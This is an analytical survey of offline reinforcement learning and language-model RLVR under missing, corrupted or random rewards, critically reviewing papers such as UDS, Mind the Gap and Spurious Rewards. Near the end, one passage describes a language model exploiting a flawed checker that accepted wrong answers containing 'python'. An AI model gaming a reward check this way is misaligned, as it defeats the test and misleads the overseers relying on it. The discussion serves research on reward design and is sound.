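Engineers often have a few recordings of a task labelled with rewards and many unlabelled recordings of other behaviour. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fill in every missing label with the lowest reward the task can give, then run an ordinary offline RL algorithm on all the data. They shift the reward scale so that this minimum is zero and call the method unlabeled data sharing (UDS).

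To use UDS, an engineer needs some correct labels and must know the lowest possible reward. If a task gives −1 for every step before the goal, zero is the highest reward, so leaving missing labels at a default of zero would make every unlabelled transition look like a success.

Even with the right scale, many of the zeros will be wrong. Let $f(s,a)$ be the fraction of a state-action pair's recordings that have labels. Averaging the correct labels with the zeros turns the reward $r(s,a)$ into $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If $f$ is the same everywhere, every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The learned policy may still become more cautious, because the rewards are smaller relative to any penalty for unfamiliar actions.

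The ranking can change if $f$ differs between actions. Suppose action A is worth 0.8 and action B is worth 0.3, and each has 100 labelled recordings. If each also has 900 unlabelled recordings, which count as zero reward, their averages fall to 0.08 and 0.03, so A still looks better. If B instead has only 100 unlabelled recordings, its average is 0.15 and the algorithm ranks B higher.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound that weighs this bias against the benefit of more data. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the behaviour policy of the combined dataset, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $d^\pi$ the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits. The learned policy's return is at least that of $\pi_\beta$, plus a term for policy improvement, minus a sampling error and the reward bias

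$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big]\,\big[1-f(s,a)\big]\,r(s,a)$$

A state-action pair adds to the bias if it has a high reward and few labels, and the learned policy visits it less often than it appears in the data. More data reduce the sampling error, which grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the bias grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting missing rewards to zero is therefore most likely to help in long tasks with few labels and a lot of unlabelled data.

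To test this, Yu and colleagues trained hoppers with CQL on 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. They also tried conservative data sharing (CDS), which adds only the unlabelled transitions with high conservative value estimates. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros with selection | Correct labels throughout |
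| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

When Yu and colleagues added medium data with zero rewards to expert data, the score fell from 77.1 to 64.8, although they write that the zeros helped. Correct labels gave 64.6, so the medium data itself must have caused the drop, not the wrong labels. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, however, the zeros lowered the score, whereas correct labels would have raised it.

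The largest gains came from adding expert recordings, and imitation could account for most of them. In Li, Misra and colleagues' experiments on the survival instinct, a policy cloned from the expert hopper data scored 110.6 without any reward. Yu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a policy cloned from the combined data, so they do not show how much the correct labels contributed.

Imitation is a less likely explanation for the Meta-World results, where the shared recordings show a robot arm opening and closing the same door and drawer. Average success rose from 33.4% with labelled data alone to 56.4% when the shared data was added with zero rewards, and to 71.2% when only a selected part of it was added with zero rewards. Selection with correct rewards gave 70.1%. Around 60% of the shared data showed success at the task in question, so many of the zero rewards were wrong.

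The obvious alternative is to predict the missing rewards with a model fitted to the known ones. This method averaged 41.0% on the same four tasks. In two mazes where a four-legged robot earned a reward only for reaching the goal, it scored 0, while UDS scored 82.7 and 33.1. Yu and colleagues point out that a predicted reward can overrate a transition, which a zero never does, and that training will favor the overrated transitions. But prediction was far better at closing the door, succeeding 99.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for zeros.

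A pessimistic reward model would fall between these two methods. It would predict each missing label and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as some reward models for language models do. With the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty, an action with 100 labels averaging 0.8 would receive 0.7 for its unlabelled recordings, and an action with no labels would receive zero. UDS gives zero in both cases, so it doesn't use the evidence about the first action, but it also doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, which is hard to get from a neural network. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives further theoretical support for using unlabelled data, in a more general setting than a table of states and actions.

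### Correcting a reward with an expert's behaviour

Zeros do not help when labels are present but wrong. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, use recordings of an expert to correct such labels. Their method, Reward Gap Minimization (RGM), adds a learned correction $\Delta r$ to the training reward $\tilde r$, which gives $\hat r=\tilde r+\Delta r$. It then solves two nested problems:

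$$\text{inner:}\quad \hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\hat r(s,a)]-\alpha\,D\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\mathcal D}\big)$$

$$\text{outer:}\quad \min_{\Delta r}\;D\big(d^{\hat\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}\big)$$

Here $d^{\mathcal D}$ and $d^E$ are the distributions of state-action pairs in the dataset and in the expert recordings, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The inner problem is pessimistic RL with the corrected reward. The outer problem adjusts the correction until the resulting policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert. For example, if the labels favour standing still but the expert hopper runs, the inner policy stands still, and the outer problem then raises the reward for running.

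RGM never has to run the policy to find out what it visits. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the inner solution assigns each recorded transition a weight

$$\frac{d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-V(s)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

where $V$ is a value function that the method learns at the same time. The weight is high for actions that turn out better than expected. A separate network learns to tell expert transitions from the others, which provides an estimate of $d^E/d^{\mathcal D}$ for comparison. The final policy imitates the recorded actions in proportion to their weights, much as AWR does.

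The main test used 12 D4RL datasets, with one expert recording of 1,000 steps for each robot. Li, Hu and colleagues reversed the sign of either a random half of the reward labels or all of them. These are the average scores:

| Method | Correct labels | Half reversed | All reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
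| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 44.4 |

*Mind the Gap* gives RGM's last average as 41.9, but the 12 scores in its table average 44.4. RGM is clearly much less sensitive to the labels than the other three algorithms, although it does slightly worse than they do when the labels are correct.

If the half of the labels that are reversed were chosen at random, the positive and negative labels for similar transitions cancel, so the average label is about zero however good the action is. But RGM's correction also takes each label as an input, and the hopper's intended reward is usually positive, so a negative label is often a reversed one. RGM may have learned to undo the reversals, or it may have relied on the expert recording.

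When all the labels were reversed, RGM was only about five points better than behaviour cloning, which averaged 39.5 without any reward. RGM beat behaviour cloning on seven datasets and lost on four. On hopper-medium-replay, it scored 44.5 against 18.1 for behaviour cloning, but on walker2d-medium it scored 38.4 against 75.3. The amount of expert data seems to affect RGM's performance more than the quality of the labels does. Increasing the number of expert recordings from 10 to 80 raised its average from 51.4 to 70.6, whereas correcting the half-reversed labels in the main test added only two points.

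The failures of the other algorithms also help to interpret the survival-instinct experiments. Li, Hu and colleagues ran published code on the D4RL datasets and do not mention removing the falls or tuning the algorithms for reversed rewards. On halfcheetah-medium-expert with reversed labels, CQL scored 11.1, compared with 42.4 in the experiments by Li, Misra and colleagues. Halfcheetah episodes never end early, so missing falls cannot explain the difference. It probably comes from tuning the pessimism, although the implementations may differ in other ways. IQL scored about the same in both studies on that dataset, but on walker2d-medium it scored 22.0 in the study by Li, Hu and colleagues and 53.3 in the other. An engineer who runs these algorithms with standard settings should not expect them to tolerate a reversed reward.

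Other kinds of imperfect reward gave less striking results:

- **Noise.** Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced RGM's average to 49.4, and a standard deviation of 10 reduced it to 45.0. Noise that averages zero does not change which policies are best, so this tests how well the method estimates a correct reward.
- **Sparse rewards.** In two mazes with a reward only at the goal, RGM succeeded 13.7% and 3.3% of the time, while TD3+BC, CQL and IQL never succeeded. RGM had 30 successful recordings to learn from. The comparison also left out a standard adjustment, subtracting 1 from every reward, that the developers of CQL and IQL use in these mazes.
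- **Data from other tasks.** With recordings from a second task added to the data, RGM earned an average return of 667, against 495 for CDS and 391 for CDS with zero labels. These tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so a zero label discards more information than it does when only success counts.

RGM can correct a label only if the expert's behaviour gives evidence against it. In a small grid world, the labels penalised several squares with fires and some harmless squares on the expert's route. RGM removed the penalties on the harmless squares and kept those on the fires. But it would probably have kept a false penalty far from the route, because the expert's recorded behaviour would be the same whether or not that square was dangerous.

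### Building a reward from demonstrations alone

If there are no labels at all, demonstrations can supply the whole reward. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, reward an agent for doing what the demonstrator often did. They describe each state-action pair by a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ and add up the features that tend to follow it in the demonstrations:

$$M(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[M(s',a')\big]$$

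This sum is called a successor representation, and its length $\lVert M(s,a)\rVert_2$ is the reward. It roughly counts how often the demonstrator visited the pair. Training also adds noise to the recorded states and actions and lowers the reward of these altered copies according to their distance from the originals, so that the network doesn't assign high rewards to unfamiliar behaviour. This makes the reward pessimistic, but only close to the demonstrations.

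The method requires demonstrators who usually behave well. It might also give little reward to emergency braking, which prevents accidents but which expert drivers rarely do.

Azad and colleagues compared policies trained on this reward with behaviour cloning and, where the data included rewards, with policies trained on the intended reward. The table shows some results for SparseQL, an offline RL algorithm related to IQL, averaged over five runs.

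| Task | Clone | Intended reward | SR-Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 108.7 | 110.3 | 109.6 |
| Halfcheetah | 104.9 | 106.2 | 106.0 |
| Opening a door | 76.9 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Hammering a nail | 114.3 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
| Stacking cubes | 51.4 | – | 71.0 |
| Turning a tap | 20.3 | – | 51.6 |

The SR-Reward paper concludes that SR-Reward is about as informative as the intended reward for the running robots. The scores do not show this, because the cloned policy did almost as well without any reward. SR-Reward also outperformed the intended reward on the hammer task, but this is weak evidence because the cloned policy outperformed the intended reward there too, by a wide margin.

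Door opening, cube stacking and tap turning are more informative because imitation alone did much worse there. But the RL algorithm's advantage may still come from how it handles the data rather than from the reward, as ATAC's did with zero rewards on hopper-medium. Training SparseQL on the same demonstrations with zero or random rewards would test this, but the main experiments do not include that control. They do compare training with and without the altered copies, which helped most on the harder tasks. However, the RL algorithm also trains on those copies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

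Azad and colleagues also selected the best version of each policy by testing it in the simulator every 10,000 training steps. An engineer with no reward and no access to the environment could not select a version this way. They then ran fresh tests on the selected versions, so lucky episodes in the earlier tests did not count towards the final scores, but those scores still benefited from the selection.

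### When an adversary alters part of the data

Another way to deal with unreliable labels is to assume a limit on how many are wrong. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies how good a policy a learner can guarantee under such a limit. An adversary inspects a dataset of $N$ transitions and can replace up to $\epsilon N$ of them with anything, and the learner sees only the altered dataset.

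They prove that some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data and an adversary that alters only rewards. In the worst case, this loss is at least proportional to $dH\epsilon$, where $H$ is the episode length and $d$ is the number of features that describe the problem. For a table of states and actions, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

The loss grows with $d$ because the adversary can concentrate its changes on one pair. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs equally often and the adversary may alter 0.5% of the transitions. It can make all its changes to one pair and alter half of that pair's labels. If the true reward is always 0, changing half the labels to 1 raises their average to 0.5. Suppose another action is worth 0.25. The learner cannot tell whether the first action is worth 0.5 or 0, so either choice could lose 0.25 at every step. Collecting more data of the same kind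 does not help, because the adversary can alter half of the new labels too.

Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come fairly close to this limit. If the data cover every direction in feature space, it is enough to replace ordinary regression with outlier-resistant regression, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $\epsilon$. The guarantee becomes meaningless once $\epsilon$ exceeds the coverage of the least-covered direction. With less complete coverage, the algorithm needs a pessimism penalty that grows with $\epsilon$, so someone has to supply an upper bound on the corruption.

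No algorithm can avoid that requirement, as a choice between two actions shows. A dataset of 10,000 trials contains 100 trials of action A, all with a reward of 1, and 9,900 trials of action B, with an average of 0.5. Either the data are clean and A is worth 1, or an adversary has altered 1% of the data and A is really worth 0. Both histories produce the same dataset:

| | Data are clean | 1% of the data are false |
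| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from choosing A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from choosing B | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that performs well on all clean datasets has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 if the data are false. If the learner knows that up to 1% of the data may be false, it can justify choosing B, but it then loses 0.5 if the data are clean. An online learner could instead try A a few more times.

Later work extends the theory without removing this obstacle. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the total amount of corruption instead of the fraction of altered transitions, and give less weight to uncertain samples. It is enough for the data to cover one good policy, but the method still requires the amount of corruption to be known. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) studies corruption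 in human preference data. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) studies it in sparse problems, where only a few features matter. Sparsity is a natural case to study when the loss grows with the number of features.

### Why a few false labels can do more harm than a million

These limits seem to contradict the survival-instinct experiments. Zhang and colleagues show that altering 1% of the data can ruin a policy, whereas Li, Misra and colleagues replaced every reward label and still trained policies that performed well on the hopper task.

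The results are compatible because they concern different datasets. A worst-case bound shows that every algorithm fails on some problem, but a particular dataset may be much easier. In the choice between A and B, the data include both actions, and one is worse by 0.5. The data therefore have no useful positive bias, and the labels may be false, so neither condition for double robustness holds. If B were the better action and the dataset contained only trials of B, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would choose B whatever the labels were.

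The fraction of altered labels is also a poor measure of harm. Potential-based shaping can change every label in a dataset without changing the best policy. In the example of A and B, however, 100 false labels out of 10,000 reversed the choice between them.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary can also invent transitions, and pessimism doesn't protect against these if the algorithm treats them as genuine. In the lava-and-key example, the agent avoids the lava because the recordings stop there. The adversary could add false records in which the agent stays in the lava indefinitely with a reward of zero. With reversed labels, entering the lava would then be worth 1, and going to the key would still be worth −9. The agent would walk into the lava however pessimistic it was, because the data would now include what happens there.

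## Language models that improve under random or incorrect rewards

Some language models score much higher on a standard mathematics test after training on coin-flip rewards, which contain no information about the answers. This is not offline RL, because the model learns from new answers it writes during training instead of from a fixed dataset. The model's existing knowledge makes up for the bad reward, as a biased dataset can in offline RL, because earlier training on text has already made some ways of answering far more likely than others.

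The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A program checks each answer, for instance against an answer key, and rewards it only if it is correct. Gupta and Joshi explain in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) that this replaces the learned reward model with an inexpensive test that needs no human judgements.

### Five rewards for the same model

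In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, the set of 500 mathematics problems they used to test it.

| Reward | Responses that earn it | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
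| Correct | Those with the right answer | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer before training | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a wrong answer | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | Each with a 50% chance | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. They raised accuracy more slowly, whereas accuracy under the format reward fell by about eight points in the second half of training. Changing the probability of a random reward had little effect on the final gain. Even at 0.1%, which rewards about one response in a batch of 1,024, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At zero, accuracy did not change, because a constant reward gives this algorithm nothing to learn from.

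The incorrect-reward condition is milder than it sounds. Shao and colleagues kept the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers are close to the right one, so the reward still favours mostly sound reasoning. The model must also state an answer that the program can read to get the reward. Some of the labels may also have been right. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that built supposedly wrong labels from a model's own mistakes, and 16.4% of those labels turned out to be correct.

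The results did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test new rewards on several families, since many published methods had been tested mainly on Qwen.

### How a coin flip can move a policy

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each question, 16 in these experiments. It compares each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the group to calculate an advantage:

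$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The update makes the words of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. With random rewards, the advantages average zero and are unrelated to what the responses contain. Most of the rewarded responses may be correct, but then most of the penalised ones are too, so the rewards do not favour correct responses. Each update still changes the model, but the changes should not push it in any consistent direction.

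Shao and colleagues argue that a safeguard in the algorithm supplies one. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of responses, and it limits how far they can go. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch (a token is a word or part of a word). The algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a token is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, the reverse happens:

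| Ratio $\rho$ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect of random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues conjecture that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. In their runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

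Models trained on random rewards without clipping did not become more accurate on average, but the lack of clipping may not be the only reason. Two of the three versions of this test avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, so the model received an eighth as many updates. The third removed the clipping term from the code, and its results varied widely between runs, with some reaching high accuracy. An individual run can therefore improve without clipping, perhaps because the random rewards happened to reinforce a useful habit.

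Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They derive an upper bound on the total effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. In their account, clipping matters because it makes the model's responses less varied.

### Useful habits and a low starting score

Strengthening a model's existing habits raises accuracy only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in prose. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

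The increase in code answers accounts for only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a 95.6% share of code would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of ten points instead of 21. The model must also have become more accurate on at least one kind of answer.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by changing how often the model used it. When they made every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. They also tried withholding the reward from any response containing the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code is evidently not the only habit involved. Rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also improved its score.

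The starting score of 49.4% may be misleading. Shao and colleagues tried several prompts before training, and the model scored 68.8% when given meaningless placeholder Latin. Measured from 68.8%, the gain from random rewards was two points and the gain from correct rewards was about ten. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Latin was the best of five prompts and other nonsense prompts did not always help, but it shows that the model could score much higher without any training.

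Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, lowers the scores of Qwen models before RLVR. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR comes from learning to cope with the template, which brings the model back to roughly its score without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several studies, arguing that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat simple prompting, which needs no training.

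### Has the model seen the test?

MATH-500 is public, so the model's training text may have included its problems and answers. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

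This is strong evidence that the model memorised much of MATH-500, but it does not by itself show that random rewards work by making the model recall the memorised answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards, which were given only for wrong answers, quickly damaged the model's ability.

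They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and habits that help with one may not help with the other. The failure on new arithmetic therefore does not rule out other explanations. AIME, a difficult school competition, offers a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, which was released after the models, the uninformative rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Each exam has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

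In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for signs that it was retrieving stored answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text, at four points during training on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text of the problems and solutions. For Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that Qwen formed a shortcut from the question to a stored answer while its general command of the text deteriorated.

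Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to find where the improvement arises. Activations from the feed-forward parts, which other research has linked to stored facts, restored far more accuracy than those from the attention parts. The effect remained large through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. They place the trigger for retrieval in layers 18 to 20, based on this and other measurements. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular neurons raises or lowers performance on contaminated tests, which is better evidence of a cause than the perplexity results.

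Yan and colleagues treat every question that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of what they set out to show, because the model could also start getting a question right by formatting its answer better or using more code. They chose Minerva Math as one of their two main contaminated tests because its scores changed so much, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of each.

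Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a clean test and found a small gain, with the same questions improving under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this gain to better formatting and latent ability, so even on their account, memorisation does not explain all the gains.

### Stronger models and less varied answers

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, and argue that contamination alone cannot explain the gains. They propose that model strength matters. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes that random rewards can reinforce. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and each has a 50% chance of a reward. If the model is right 90% of the time, it writes an average of 1.6 wrong answers, and 0.8 of them earn a reward. If it is right 30% of the time, it writes an average of 11.2 wrong answers, and 5.6 of them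 earn a reward.

This explains why a strong model suffers less harm, but an improvement needs something more, since the same coin flips penalise half of the correct answers. Falling entropy, meaning less varied responses, is one candidate. A standard approximation for the change in entropy in one update $\pi_{\text{old}}\to\pi_{\text{new}}$ is

$$H(\pi_{\text{new}})-H(\pi_{\text{old}})\approx-\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

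If likely responses tend to earn the rewards, the covariance between probability and reward is positive and entropy falls. Random rewards make the covariance zero, so the formula predicts constant entropy. Chen and colleagues find that entropy does not stay constant, and show that the formula fails because it leaves out clipping, which lowers entropy even when the reward is random.

Making a model's answers less varied can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time and each of five wrong answers 10% of the time. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the right answer's share rises to 83%. If a wrong answer has the 50% share instead and the right answer has only 10%, the same change cuts the right answer's share to 3%. Reducing variety therefore helps on questions where the right answer is already the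 most likely one. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that lower entropy is not enough for improvement.

### Random rewards as a probe of latent ability

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses improvement under random rewards to measure what a model knows. Researchers often test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, it may have found knowledge in the model, or it may have learned the task from its training labels. Random rewards cannot teach the task because they contain no information about which answers are correct.

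Mao and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Since neither run uses its key, the responses, rewards and updates are identical at every step. Any improvement must therefore come from the starting model, the questions and the training procedure. They define a model's reachability as what it can attain under given training conditions, and estimate it by the average gain over repeated runs.

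They applied the method to OLMo-2-7B at different points in its original training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. The model first trained on a broad collection of mostly web text, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture in a stage called mid-training. The table shows the average gain in percentage points after 500 steps, over four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards.

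| Point in original training | Starting accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 billion tokens | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens, end of first stage | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The first two are clearly different, because by the end of the first stage the model could learn the task quickly when told which answers were right. The evidence for the third is weaker. Half of the eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

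One of their experiments was offline. They recorded responses from the last two models in the table, assigned random rewards, and trained both models on each fixed set. Each combination of model and set had 16 runs.

| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of first stage | End of first stage | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
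| End of first stage | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of first stage | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later model gained more on average from the same responses and rewards. Both models had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' mechanism cannot explain the difference. But the later model was also more accurate at the start, so a model's strength could still matter in some other way.

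The best scores overstate the improvement. The run that reached 80.0% contributed about 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, so the other 15 runs hardly improved. Choosing the best run also requires the answer key, so the proof that no correctness information enters the results applies only to the averages.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a mid-training model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. There were no problems to solve during training and no memorised answers to retrieve, so some runs must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical instructions. They acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as choosing words more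 reliably.

### How far the parallel with offline RL goes

In both settings, a strong starting point can make the reward nearly irrelevant to the score. The hopper started from recordings in which staying upright meant doing well, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with habits that tended to give right answers. Either kind of starting point can also favor poor behavior. A version of OLMo2-7B trained on example answers used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its prose answers. Training with format or incorrect rewards made the model worse. When Shao and colleagues withheld those rewards from answers with code, the model gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward, although neither reward identified correct answers.

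Pessimism keeps an offline policy close to a fixed dataset, whereas clipping only limits how far a language model moves from its own recent version. Small changes can add up, and Shao and colleagues also switched off the usual KL penalty. A model that generates its own training samples can therefore find and exploit a systematic error in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. Random rewards contain no such pattern to exploit, so a model that is unharmed by them may still fail badly when the reward is consistently wrong.

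The scores also measure different things. A hopper has to move in a simulator to score well, whatever its training data contained, whereas a language model can answer a test question it saw in training from memory.

Researchers still disagree about which models improve and why. Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found little or no benefit for Llama, while Chen and colleagues report gains. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards do not consistently improve reasoning and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation, but write that gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Chance may explain some of the disagreement. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, only half the runs from one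 checkpoint improved greatly, so two laboratories that each train one or two models could easily reach opposite conclusions.

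## Testing whether the reward shaped the policy

When a policy performs well, its designers may want to conclude that the reward was right. How much the performance supports this conclusion depends on how likely it would have been with a wrong reward. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

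The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the designers initially think the reward has a 50% chance of being right. In a maze where a right reward leads to success 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, and one success raises that probability to 90%. On positively biased data, the two success rates might be 95% and 90%, so the ratio is about 1.06 and one success raises the probability only to 51%. Even ten independent successes on such datasets would multiply the odds by only 1.7.

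The ratio can also fall below 1. On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the intended reward, so a very high score there would be slight evidence that the reward was wrong.

The denominator is the chance of success under a wrong reward, averaged over the ways the reward could be wrong. If half of the plausible errors still allow success 90% of the time and the other half only 10%, a policy trained on a wrong reward succeeds 50% of the time. If a policy trained on the right reward succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.8. Engineers therefore need to test the errors they suspect as well as convenient ones such as all zeros.

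### Wrong-reward controls

The direct way to estimate the denominator is to retrain the policy with labels known to be wrong. Li and colleagues recommend doing this whenever researchers evaluate an offline RL algorithm, because it separates the gains from maximising return from those due to pessimism and biased data.

Besides using zeros, constants or negated labels, engineers can shuffle the recorded labels among the transitions. Shuffling keeps the labels' range and average, which matters because the effect of a given pessimism setting depends on the size of the rewards. Everything else should stay the same, including how the dataset marks the ends of episodes. If the engineers also retune the algorithm for the wrong labels, they learn whether it could have succeeded with those labels, but not whether it would have done so with the original settings.

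Shin and colleagues summarise such a control as a degradation percentage. Let $G$ be the return with the intended reward. Let $B$ and $W$ be the best and worst of three other returns: those of policies trained on the average reward and on zeros, and that of a random policy. Then

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max(G-B,\,0)}{G-W}\times100\%$$

For AWR on maze2d-medium, this gives

$$\frac{134.6-44.8}{134.6-30.5}=86.3\%$$

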